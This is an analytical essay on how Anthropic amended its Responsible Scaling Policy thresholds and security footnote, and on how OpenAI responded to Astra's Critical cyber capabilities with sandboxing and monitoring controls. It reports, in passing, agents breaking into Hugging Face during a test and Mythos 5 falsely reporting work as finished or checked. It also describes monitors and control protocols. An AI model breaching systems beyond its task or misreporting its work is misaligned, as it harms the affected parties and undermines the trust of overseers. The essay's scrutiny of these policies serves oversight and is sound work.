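The first premise is a rule in the policy that the amendment did not change. Anthropic conceded the second in its activation report, and Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, repeated the concession on release day in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* (2025). In a later account of its testing, Anthropic again says it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons.

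Anthropic's description of the activation as "a precautionary and provisional action" complicates this a little. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), an article first published in the Substack newsletter Obsolete, was confused about the difference between treating a model as if it had reached ASL-3 and the model having reached it. Anthropic's duty is nearly the same in both cases. Its announcement acknowledges that it must strengthen its safeguards if it has "not yet determined" that a model is far enough below a threshold. Version 2.2 has no separate allowance for a model whose status is uncertain.

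The word "provisional" meant that Anthropic could return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. The word "precautionary" is more useful to the company as a defence against the charge of a breach, since it may have adopted ASL-3 before any duty began. A footnote in both versions gives this defence some support by saying that Anthropic may "choose to implement" the safeguards when it cannot rule out the risk, although the main text says it will do so. The defence covers only the time before a capability decision, and on either reading the duty applied by release day.

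Nobody outside Anthropic knows when it made the decision. If it decided after May 14, there was no breach, but it had at most eight days to approve the safeguards, confirm that the model did not need ASL-4, inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and launch. This is possible, because Anthropic had been preparing ASL-3 for months. Greenblatt hoped it was not what happened. A decision so close to the release would be worrying, and especially bad if Anthropic had delayed its tests until it had lowered the security standard.

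The fourth premise, that the security fell short of the old footnote, is the most doubtful. Greenblatt's evidence for it is the amendment itself, because he could not see why else Anthropic would have changed the requirement. The AI Lab Watch post also presumes that the company could not meet the old standard, and offers no further evidence. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic met the old footnote but did not want to keep up the measures it required. To guard fully against people who work with the weights, a company might need to have a second person inspect every command they run, or to cut the machines off from the internet, and either would slow research.

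Alternatively, staff may have believed that the company met the old footnote but could not prove it. It is hard to base an argument in a safeguards report on the phrase "most insider risk". This would explain the amendment without any lapse in security, but it would not excuse Anthropic, because the policy puts the burden of proof on the company.

Interim measures could also have kept Anthropic within its policy. Greenblatt suggested that it might have used temporary controls that were too expensive to maintain, or deleted any copies of the weights outside secure storage until the amendment took effect. A late security assessment might have exposed a weakness that the company then covered with temporary measures. He thought it would be bad to rely on such a late check, but that doing so would still have complied with the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would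 have had to share the plan for such measures with the board and the Trust, but would not have had to publish it.

The two officers had the power to interpret ambiguous passages, so they could have reached the same result without any new controls by deciding that the existing ones dealt with "most" insider risk. Anthropic would then have complied on paper, as judged by the people who were proposing to change the text.

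Anthropic probably could not have easily shown that it met the old footnote on release day. This would explain why it changed one footnote, through the board, while preparing a launch. Even a two-week notice period would have left the old text in force on May 22, and Anthropic would have had to address whether it complied. Whether the company was in breach before May 14 is much less certain, because that depends on a date and on interim measures that it has not disclosed.

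### What Anthropic and its staff have said

Anthropic does not appear to have directly answered Greenblatt's question about compliance. Obsolete asked what a commitment means if the company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, which also covers the company's dropped promise to define ASL-4, reports that a spokesperson rejected the idea that Anthropic can update the policy at any time and pointed to the defined process for making changes. As far as anyone knows, Anthropic followed that process for the footnote, but the process does not require notice.

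Perrigo (2025) reported in TIME that the nonprofit SaferAI had lowered its score for Anthropic's risk management, partly because of the amendment. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, called the amendment "very bad process". Anthropic did not immediately respond to the magazine. SaferAI had also made its method more detailed since the previous round, which explains some of the changes in scores, and Anthropic still scored highest among the companies rated, at 35 percent. The article somewhat overstates the amendment when it says Anthropic removed its commitments on insider threats, since the commitment on basic insiders remained.

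Staff said much more about the footnote six months later, in reply to a different accusation. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, pointed out that Anthropic keeps Claude's weights in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The ASL-3 standard is meant to protect against corporate espionage teams. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered such a team to take the weights, it could get physical access to the machines, and that it is extremely difficult to protect a computer from someone with that access. He concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its policy, but he did not think its choice was especially reckless. He put the chance that any of the three companies would attempt such a theft from a competitor within a year at about 6 percent.

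Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed its models, with no exceptions for cloud providers. According to Habryka, Clinton added that the May 14 update dealt with the concern. Holden Karnofsky also said that the update put this kind of theft out of scope.

Without the "minor revision" to version 2.1, Anthropic would have struggled to give this answer, because a dishonest executive at an American cloud company is not a state-compromised insider in any ordinary sense. Anthropic may have changed the footnote because it could not control the staff of its cloud providers. This would explain the wording about systems, but no one at the company has said so.

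The answer works only if the employees of another company count as insiders. Habryka took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own employees, or at most its contractors, and said everyone he asked read it the same way. Karnofsky thought a definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, supported a wider meaning. Habryka estimated that the wider meaning would exclude some 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard, rather than the 50 to 100 he and others had expected. Karnofsky did not believe that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights.

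Karnofsky then admitted that he had understood a sophisticated insider to be someone with authorised access to the weights. The footnote, which had by then been in force for six months, refers to systems that process the weights, and even after asking around he was not sure why. The difference is large in a data centre, where a technician may be able to reach a machine without having any right to see what is on it. If Karnofsky's understanding is correct, the standard covers the technician, and Habryka's accusation holds unless the machines are well protected. If the literal wording applies, the technician may be out of scope, and the standard is weaker than a senior employee believed.

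Karnofsky also gave what may be the best argument for the amendment, although it is not in the change log. At this level of capability, he worried mainly about individual terrorists or small groups, and he thought security sufficient to screen off most opportunistic attackers would contain the threat. Anthropic describes its lower, ASL-2 security standard in almost the same words. If he is right, the ASL-3 standard was too strict for CBRN-3 from the start, partly because of the old footnote. But Anthropic could have made this argument when it wrote version 2.0 in October 2024, so it does not explain why the change came eight days before a release.

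Karnofsky said he would press for a clarification in the next version of the policy. That version, 3.0, replaced most of the old structure. According to GovAI, however, Anthropic still commits to at least ASL-3 protections, including security controls, for models that reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds. The scope of ASL-3 security therefore matters for later models as well as Opus 4.

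No published audit seems to have settled whether Anthropic complied in May 2025. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it had kept its main procedural commitments. As of late May 2026, Anthropic's updates page listed no such review and no lapse from the spring of 2025, though the company had admitted several small lapses there in October 2024. Such a review could establish when the two officers made the capability decision and whether they had approved any interim measures. If they had, the plan they were required to share with the board and the Trust should still be on file. The review would not assess how good the security was.

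## Redefining the threshold: Anthropic's changes of April to July 2026

Anthropic's insider footnote of 2025 reduced the number of people that ASL-3 security had to stop, though Claude Opus 4 still needed that security. A developer can also keep its safeguards unchanged and redefine the threshold so that fewer models need them. Between April and July 2026, Anthropic rewrote the conditions for CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, and for its AI research threshold.

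Outsiders find a moved threshold harder to judge than a lowered safeguard. Anyone could compare the two versions of the insider footnote and see who had been dropped. But a moved threshold matters only if some model would have crossed the old threshold and does not cross the new one, and the developer knows far more than anyone else about what its models can do. If there is such a model, the public sees only that the developer reports it as below the threshold and releases it.

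### The two wordings of CB-2

If a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic does not have to stop its release. The company promises to extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses of the model, identify the most worrying routes to a novel weapon, and give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to them. Its non-binding recommendations for the industry also include security at roughly SL4, which the think tank RAND defines as the level that can resist most operations by the most capable states. The amendment did not change these duties or recommendations.

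Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a model crossed CB-2 if it could "significantly help threat actors" make or obtain, and then use, weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Since version 3.3 took effect on May 26, a model crosses CB-2 only if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing such weapons. A well-resourced team must be able to use the model for work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

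| Part of the threshold | Version 3.1 | Version 3.3 | Effect on the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model provides | Significant help | A working substitute for scarce expertise | Harder to meet |
| Who uses it | Threat actors, for example moderately resourced teams with expert support | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Little change, since the old team was only an example |
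| How much of the work | Making or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it | Everything from designing a new agent to spreading it | Harder to meet |
| Scale of harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Easier to meet |
| Point of comparison | None stated | What the team could do with the best AI models of 2023 | Easier to meet, or no change |

The last row uses a fixed comparison with 2023 to prevent slow drift. If testers instead compared each new model with the best one already on sale, every model might look like a small step, and none would ever cross the threshold.

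### Revision or clarification?

Anthropic says on its policy page that version 3.3 "revises" the threshold. Two days after that version, it released Claude Opus 4.8 with a system card, the report it publishes on a model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 prints the old and new wordings side by side and describes the change as "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold". It counts version 3.3 as a minor update.

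Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who reviews Anthropic's system cards, objected to this in *Claude Opus 4.8: The System Card*. He said the new threshold was "strictly harder" to pass and that the change weakened the policy. He thought it should be called a "revision" rather than a "clarification". He had learned of the amendment only from the system card and wished Anthropic had done more to announce it.

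He mainly objected to the idea that a shortage of top specialists is the only barrier that matters. Anyone who wants to build a novel weapon faces many obstacles, which together protect the public even if none would be enough alone. He also doubted that the work needs a world-leading virologist, since a well-funded state might have a chance with a group of second-tier ones. He saw no reason why a model should have to cover the whole project before it counts as dangerous.

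A model could be dangerous without replacing any specialist. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a project has five steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success. The project succeeds about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵). If a model raises the chance at each step to 70 percent, the project succeeds about 17 percent of the time (0.7⁵), a more than fivefold increase that most people would call significant help.

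"Strictly harder" is still a slight overstatement, because the scale of harm also changed. A model that could replace a specialist in developing a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19, but no worse, would cross the new threshold and not the old one. This probably matters little in practice, because Anthropic's published tests measure how much a model helps with difficult biology and do not appear to distinguish a weapon on the scale of COVID-19 from a much worse one. The amount of help decides the result, and the new threshold clearly requires more of it.

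The best argument for the amendment is that "significantly help" was too vague to test, since even a good search engine or a textbook helps. Anthropic can investigate the narrower question of whether a model can stand in for a specialist by comparing the work of generalists who use the model with that of specialists. Mowshowitz could see why someone might take Anthropic's position, though he thought the bar was too high. But a developer can make a vague threshold testable without raising it, for example by specifying how much the model would have to increase a project's chance of success.

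Anthropic defends the word "clarification" by saying it believes that its past arguments for why a model did not cross the old threshold would also show that the model does not cross the new one. But that would be expected if the new threshold were higher, so it is weak evidence that the change was only a clarification. Critics worry about a model that is above the old threshold but below the new one, a case Anthropic's statement does not cover.

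Anthropic's use of the old wording is better evidence in its favour. It assessed Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model that spring, under version 3.1 and found that the model did not cross CB-2 because it was limited in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and deciding which hypotheses were worth pursuing. These limits suggest that a model cannot replace a leading scientist, but they are weak evidence that it cannot significantly help one. Anthropic therefore seems to have been using something like the new test before writing it down. If so, version 3.3 clarified the company's practice, but it still changed the published rule.

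The dispute made no practical difference for Opus 4.8. The model was weaker overall than Mythos Preview, so Anthropic relied on its finding for Mythos Preview and ran automated tests but no expert trials. In one test, models had to design RNA sequences from a small set of measurements. Opus 4.8 scored below the 75th percentile of 57 human participants on design, but did better than 90 percent of them at predicting how given sequences would perform. Mowshowitz wanted Anthropic to disclose when a model crossed the old threshold but not the new one, and he believed this was not the case for Opus 4.8.

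Anthropic remained unsure how far Opus 4.8 might speed up weapons development by people who already had the expertise. The old wording explicitly covered such people, giving a team with expert support as its example. They matter much less under the new wording, because a team that already has the scarce expertise does not need a substitute for it.

### Mythos 5 under the old wording

The amendment had its first test on June 9, 2026, two weeks after it took effect, when Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 has extra filters and is for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted and is available only to vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair reports that the model does not cross the CB-2 threshold, but calls this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models" and places Mythos 5 close to the threshold.

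The strongest evidence for crossing the threshold came from an exercise with six PhD biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease and three general microbiologists. Each worked with an expert in using language models. The teams had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered form of rice blast, a fungus that attacks rice. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

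The trial was too small to show that generalists with Mythos 5 are better than specialists with it. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would still take the top two of six places one time in five (3/6 × 2/5). But specialists should normally win a contest in their own field, and here they did not. The trial also had no teams working without the model, so the time saved is only the graders' estimate.

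Other results were mixed. In a separate trial, five teams of three each planned a catastrophic biological attack. The non-experts reported that the model gave moderate to high help with most steps and the least help with acquiring and producing the agent. Reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. Chemists who tested the model rated its help at or near specialist level in a few areas, but they also found arithmetic errors and invented quantities that it presented as confidently as real ones.

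Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not meet the CB-2 threshold, mainly because the model was weak at coming up with new ideas and had poor strategic judgement. It tended to extend a user's plan without challenging it, and sometimes carried out plans containing flaws it had already identified. Anthropic also discounted the good test results somewhat, because AI models often do worse in real work than in well-defined tests. The company could not check in a laboratory whether any of the designs would work.

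These are sensible reasons for saying that Mythos 5 cannot replace a leading specialist from start to finish. But Anthropic thinks the model may already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. Without the condition "from start to finish", Anthropic would have had a much harder time keeping Mythos 5 below even the new threshold.

Under the old, lower threshold, a model crossed CB-2 if it could "significantly help threat actors". Anthropic says on the first pages of the system card that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". "Uplift" is the field's word for help with doing harm, so this is very close to the old wording. Anthropic also says that the model can probably speed up expert teams developing novel biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success.

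On an ordinary reading of version 3.1, Mythos 5 probably crossed CB-2. Anthropic could still have argued that it did not. The old wording covered only weapons with the potential to do far more damage than COVID-19, and the company does not say whether its statement about uplift extends to those. It could also have pointed to Mythos Preview, which it had cleared under the old wording because of much the same weaknesses. Had Anthropic kept its earlier practice, it might have cleared Mythos 5 anyway, but it would have had to say in one document both that the model significantly uplifts threat actors and that it does not significantly help them.

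Anthropic did not publish a verdict under the old wording. Its system card for Opus 4.8, where the change made no difference, includes both versions of the threshold. The Mythos 5 card's account of the assessment process cites only version 3.3 and does not compare the two.

Anthropic probably knew a good deal about Mythos 5 when it adopted the amendment. Staff had used the model extensively before its release, and the expert trials used an earlier snapshot of it. It would have been difficult to recruit the scientists, run the trials and have outside experts grade the results in the 14 days between the amendment and the launch. The people who approved the change could therefore probably guess which model it would affect, although this does not show that Anthropic changed the threshold because of Mythos 5.

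The amendment seems to have affected the verdict on whether Fable 5 had crossed CB-2 more than it affected the model's safeguards. Anthropic gave Fable 5 new filters that block advanced biology research and pass such requests to a weaker model, and it planned to give vetted researchers access to the full capabilities. These measures are close to what it promises for a model that has crossed CB-2, which counts against the view that it moved the threshold to avoid the work of protecting the model.

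Security was the larger gap. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 controls and conceded that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of accessing the unprotected capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. It did not think states were prioritizing this. If Anthropic had found that Mythos 5 crossed CB-2, its next Risk Report would have had to discuss whether the company met its own recommendation of roughly SL4 security. Anthropic could have kept selling the model, but it would have had to explain publicly why it did not follow its own advice to the rest of the industry.

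Uncertainty about the model would also have mattered more under the 2025 policy, which put the burden of proof on Anthropic. The current policy only requires Anthropic to discuss whether it believes the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic would have found it hard to clear a model "near the border" under the earlier rule, whichever wording of CB-2 applied.

Anthropic has used the new wording for later models. It treated Claude Opus 5, released in July, as able to help with known weapons (CB-1) but not as crossing CB-2. In September it concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of replacing rare experts, and it kept the biology filters it had introduced with Fable 5.

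*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review posted on LessWrong, agrees with Anthropic, based on the public evidence, that the model probably does not cross CB-2. But the reviewers thought Anthropic's finding depended too heavily on the subjective judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom had assessed help with chemical weapons. Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of the finding. The reviewers also suspected that one automated test understated the model's ability because, by their estimate, the human participants had received two to ten times as many resources. They assessed the model only against the new wording of the threshold, so their review does not establish whether it would have stayed below the threshold under the old wording.

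### The AI research threshold in April

The AI research threshold has a wider effect than CB-2 because Anthropic also uses it to define a "highly capable" model, so changing the threshold also changes when two other commitments apply. An outside reviewer must examine any Risk Report that covers a highly capable model and has important redactions. Anthropic has also promised to delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

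A developer can meet the threshold in two ways. The first is met if its models become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. This part did not change between versions 3.1 and 3.4. The second is met if AI dramatically speeds up AI progress, and Anthropic has defined this in three different ways.

| Version | What counts as dramatic acceleration | What must follow if the trend continues |
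|---|---|---|
| 3.0, February 24 | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in a single year | (not part of the wording Anthropic later clarified) |
| 3.1, April 2 | Twice the progress expected without significant help from AI | Progress "could" accelerate further |
| 3.4, July 8 | Twice that expected rate, and also twice the fastest sustained rate seen without such help | Further acceleration "seems likely" |

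Anthropic changed the February wording because it could mean doubling either the rate of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. It said it had meant the rate of progress. The two differ considerably. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain.

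Suppose AI doubles researchers' productivity, and this doubles the pace at which methods improve, while computing power still triples each year. Methods become nine times as efficient in a year, so the overall gain is 3 × 9, or 27-fold. That is only one and a half normal years of progress (27 = 9^1.5). A company in this position would have met the February threshold on one reading, but would be well short of the April one.

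For anyone who had read the threshold as being about productivity, version 3.1 raised it. But the change in the comparison could lower it. If AI progress without help from AI would by now be slower than it was in 2018–2024, twice the expected rate is easier to reach than twice the historical rate. The new comparison also relies on an estimate rather than the historical record, because nobody can observe how fast AI would have progressed without that help.

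Anthropic first applied the new wording to Mythos Preview, later in April. The company found that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of progress. It used the same two arguments for Mythos 5 in June. Its staff had found that Mythos 5 made mistakes a competent colleague would not. In 16 of 886 samples of ordinary work, for example, the model reported a job as finished or checked when it was not.

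The evidence on the pace of progress is less convincing. Mythos Preview had risen above the earlier trend on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Mythos 5 scored 161.3, against 158.9 for the best version of Mythos Preview, and was about as far above the old trend line. Anthropic argued that if progress were self-reinforcing, the gap should have widened. But the uncertainty range for Mythos 5 was 157.3 to 165.4, more than three times as wide as the 2.4-point gain. Some of the error may cancel out because both models were given similar tests, but two models in about two months are a poor basis for ruling out an acceleration.

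Anthropic's other evidence was either unpublished or no longer useful for ruling out the danger. For competitive reasons, Anthropic withheld most of its internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research, though it said they were well short of showing a doubling. Mythos 5 had beaten the top human thresholds on all but one of the automated research tasks. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more time and information to make a more confident assessment.

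### The AI research threshold in July

A month after releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic raised the threshold again. According to the change log for version 3.4, people had asked whether the threshold would be met if AI progress stayed constant or slowed down but was still dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. Anthropic did not want this case to count, because the threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and progress may continue at the same pace if AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere.

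To meet the threshold under version 3.1, the current rate of progress had to be at least twice the rate expected without significant help from AI. Under version 3.4, it must also be at least twice the fastest rate sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.

Any rate that satisfies the new rule also satisfies the old one, so the threshold can only have become harder to meet. Suppose, using invented figures, that the fastest past rate was 15 points a year on some index, that progress without AI would have fallen to 7, and that AI keeps it at 15. That rate meets the old rule, which required 14 points, but not the new one, which requires 30. The other change, from "could" to "seems likely", also makes the threshold harder to meet, since many things that could happen are not likely. Mowshowitz used the phrase "strictly harder" about a different amendment, but it fits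 this one better.

Anthropic's reason is good if the only danger is runaway acceleration, but the safeguards it recommends at this threshold also address other dangers. It warns, for example, that AI systems might by then be doing much of the research behind its risk assessments and could manipulate the evidence. In the invented example, AI is responsible for more than half of all progress, so the people checking its work have this problem whether or not progress is accelerating. Anthropic has a separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, which already applies to its recent models, but its recommendations there are less demanding.

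The new rule does have a practical advantage, because outsiders could check half of its condition. They can estimate past progress from published test results, whereas the rate expected without AI is guesswork. But the half based on past progress can also keep the threshold from being met when the other half is satisfied.

Version 3.4 also changed which models a Risk Report has to cover. Anthropic can now choose a date up to 30 days before publication and leave out models it deployed after that date. It said this would make thorough reports easier to write, because staff would not have to add very recent changes at short notice. However, a report may now omit the newest model Anthropic has deployed by the time of publication.

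Opus 5, released later in July, was the first new model after the amendment. Anthropic found that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers and had not met the test for dramatic acceleration. The amendment probably did not change this result, since Opus 5 was about as good at AI research as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had cleared under the older rule, which was easier to trigger.

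The August 2026 Risk Report was a closer case, since METR calculated from it that the speed-up was a factor of 1.97. If that factor compares current progress with progress without AI, Anthropic was 1.5 percent short of the April rule. The second comparison would then have put Anthropic somewhat further from the threshold, provided that past progress had at times been faster than the rate now expected without AI. Anthropic did not declare the threshold met in August.

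When it did so in November, it presumably applied the July wording, since its updates page showed no later version of the policy. If Anthropic was right in June that it had not yet met the easier rule, the harder July rule delayed its decision by at most five months. METR reviewed the August report during that time anyway, so Anthropic did not avoid outside scrutiny of its claims about AI research.

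## Standards left unwritten until a model reaches them

Anyone can check the changes to the insider footnote and to CB-2 by comparing the old text with the new. If a developer names a higher safety level but leaves its safeguards unspecified until a model reaches it, there is no earlier standard to compare, so nobody can show that the developer loosened it. The developer writes the standard already knowing how the model did in testing and what safeguards the company can build in time.

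Suppose a company's monitoring system catches 80 percent of a model's sabotage attempts. If the company promised 95 percent a year ago, it must improve the system or publicly amend the promise. If it promised only to set a figure later, it can see the result first and then decide that 80 percent is enough.

Companies differ in how much they leave unwritten. In version 2.1 of its policy, from March 2025, Anthropic described the weapons capability (CBRN-4) that would require ASL-4 safeguards, but put off the details of those safeguards. It set neither a threshold nor safeguards for cyberattacks, and planned to decide on both in a later version.

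### Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, committed the company "to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", and likewise for later levels. On the day Claude Opus 4 came out under ASL-3, the journalist Garrison Lovely reported in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company had not kept this promise. According to Lovely, Anthropic had promised that before training an ASL-3 model it would define both the ASL-4 capability thresholds and "warning sign evaluations", which are tests meant to show that a model is getting close to those thresholds.

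Anthropic undid the promise in two steps. In October 2024 it stopped specifying its tests in advance and required staff to argue that each model was far enough below the thresholds. It said its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. The promise to define the ASL-4 tests early no longer fit this policy, but Anthropic did not mention the promise in that version's change log. Five months later, in the log for version 2.1, it wrote that it had "decided not to maintain a commitment to define ASL-N+1 evaluations" by the time it develops ASL-N models.

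Anthropic's stated reason was that capability thresholds do not fall naturally into levels, so keeping the old promise would add needless complexity. This has some merit, since CBRN-3 requires both ASL-3 standards and AI R&D-4 requires only the security one, so "reaching ASL-3" could mean different things. But Anthropic could have restated the promise for each danger separately, for example by defining the next weapons threshold and its tests before any model reached the current one. It could also have given the same reason in October 2024, when it first separated thresholds from safeguards, so the reason does not explain why Anthropic dropped the promise in March.

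Version 2.1 took effect 52 days before the release of Opus 4, longer than the month that Anthropic allowed for testing and a decision. But the promise applied to training, which starts long before a release. If Anthropic was already training Opus 4 in March 2025, it may have dropped the promise after the deadline for keeping it had passed.

Anthropic still had to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. That deadline is hard to meet because a company usually learns that a model has crossed a threshold by testing it, when much of the training is over. Unless Anthropic correctly predicts when a model will cross a threshold, it will learn that the deadline applied only after it has passed. The 2023 promise set an earlier deadline, requiring the work on ASL-4 to be done while the company was still preparing for ASL-3.

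### What was missing when Opus 4 came out

After Lovely published his article, Anthropic correctly told him that its policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4, and he added this to the text. Version 2.1 had withdrawn Anthropic's promise but also fulfilled a good part of it. It introduced CBRN-4, which a model would reach if it could bring a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. It also separated AI R&D-5 from AI R&D-4. An Anthropic employee who defended the company online counted AI R&D-4 as an ASL-4 threshold too, but it requires only ASL-3 security.

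| Part of ASL-4 | Did the 2023 promise cover it? | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Yes | Defined, as CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 |
| Warning-sign tests fixed in advance | Yes | Not defined |
| Security standard | Only if "define ASL-4" includes safeguards | One line: it would protect against theft of the weights by state-level attackers |
| Deployment standard | Only if "define ASL-4" includes safeguards | Left for a future update |

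Lovely wrote that the policy did not publicly define ASL-4. It did define the thresholds, but not the safeguards or the tests, and Anthropic's reply addressed only the thresholds. The missing tests are a clearer departure from the 2023 promise than the missing safeguards, because none of the specific commitments Lovely describes covers safeguards.

Anthropic needed the thresholds to release Opus 4 because it had to show that the model did not require ASL-4. It concluded that it could. Otherwise, it would have had to write the missing ASL-4 safeguards with a finished model waiting for release.

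Lovely's word "quietly" is partly fair. Anthropic disclosed the removal seven weeks before the release, where its policy required it to, in the change log on the last page of the version 2.1 file. A reader who commented on the article pointed out that the change log in version 2.2 includes it too. But few people would have found the passage, which is under the heading "Iterative Commitment" in an entry that presents the whole update as a clarification of the thresholds. Lovely's article at first missed the disclosure. He later added that a marked-up PDF linked from Anthropic's version history page discusses the change, though the page does not explicitly mention it. When he asked about the promise, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, although the company's own log lists the removal under March 2025.

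### OpenAI's instruction to halt

OpenAI also left the standards for its highest level unwritten, but it said what would happen in the meantime. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, sets Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. For all three, the instruction is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI said it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the time, listed the unspecified response to Critical capabilities among the framework's important gaps.

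A halt is a good default, because a developer that leaves the standard unwritten delays its own work. But OpenAI's halt lasts only until the company has *specified* suitable safeguards, and the company itself judges whether they are strong enough. Elsewhere the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so OpenAI could not comply just by writing a list. The framework's rules on capability decisions also leave open whether a model counts as Critical when OpenAI cannot rule it out. Anthropic's policy at the time addressed this explicitly.

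In May 2026, ten weeks before it needed the missing standard, OpenAI had a chance to write it in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations. The document's top tier for cyberattacks repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word, but the section on safety measures promises only "appropriate" ones tailored to each model, with no separate list for the top tier. When it announced the document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

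### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded from evidence a few days old that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

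Part of what became the Critical standard began as a response to an accident. Earlier that summer, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training, including some of Astra's, while it strengthened the security of its research systems.

| Date | What OpenAI did | Effect on work already under way |
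|---|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face breach | Began to require stronger isolation and wider monitoring | Two-week pause in some frontier training |
| August 7 | Said it could not rule out Critical and tightened the controls on Astra | Pause for Astra activities that did not yet meet the new controls |
| August 18 | Described the new requirements in more detail | Many workloads still paused, and the largest planned training run on hold |
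| August 28 | Had new safety and security requirements in place for that run | Run restarted |
| September 1 | Named Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | Some smaller experimental runs still held back |
| September 3 | Published the system card and began the rollout | None announced |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) gives the fullest account of the rules for development. Any work that runs code written by a model must take place in a stronger sandbox, a sealed-off environment that limits what the code can reach. Riskier work must be cut off from the internet securely enough that one breach does not open a path out. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of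 the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

Before the breach, OpenAI mainly monitored the training runs and internal uses it thought riskiest. The new system covers all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. After August 7, OpenAI extended the system to every use of Astra with tools.

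OpenAI published the standard for release on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI must robustly prevent malicious users from using Astra for the kinds of attack that define the Critical threshold. It must also quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own, a requirement that also applies during development.

OpenAI thus wrote the standard in stages over several weeks, in blog posts and internal requirements. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that a rewrite of the framework was in progress. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI quoted the cyber threshold from version 2 and did not mention a new version. It seems to have named a model Critical before making the update it had expected to make first.

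OpenAI applied the new rules to training already under way. Its staff reviewed the research workloads one by one and kept those that fell short on hold until they complied, moving safety and alignment work to the new systems first. But the rules could not cover the earlier training that had made Astra so capable. OpenAI's framework requires Critical safeguards during development, yet the company learned that it needed them by testing a model it had already largely developed. If the safeguards for development are still unwritten when the test results arrive, they will come too late for at least one model.

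### Should OpenAI have stopped work on Astra?

On August 7, OpenAI paused only the Astra activities that did not meet its strengthened controls, and on August 18 it said that some Astra training and evaluations did meet them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, although the word in the framework is "halt".

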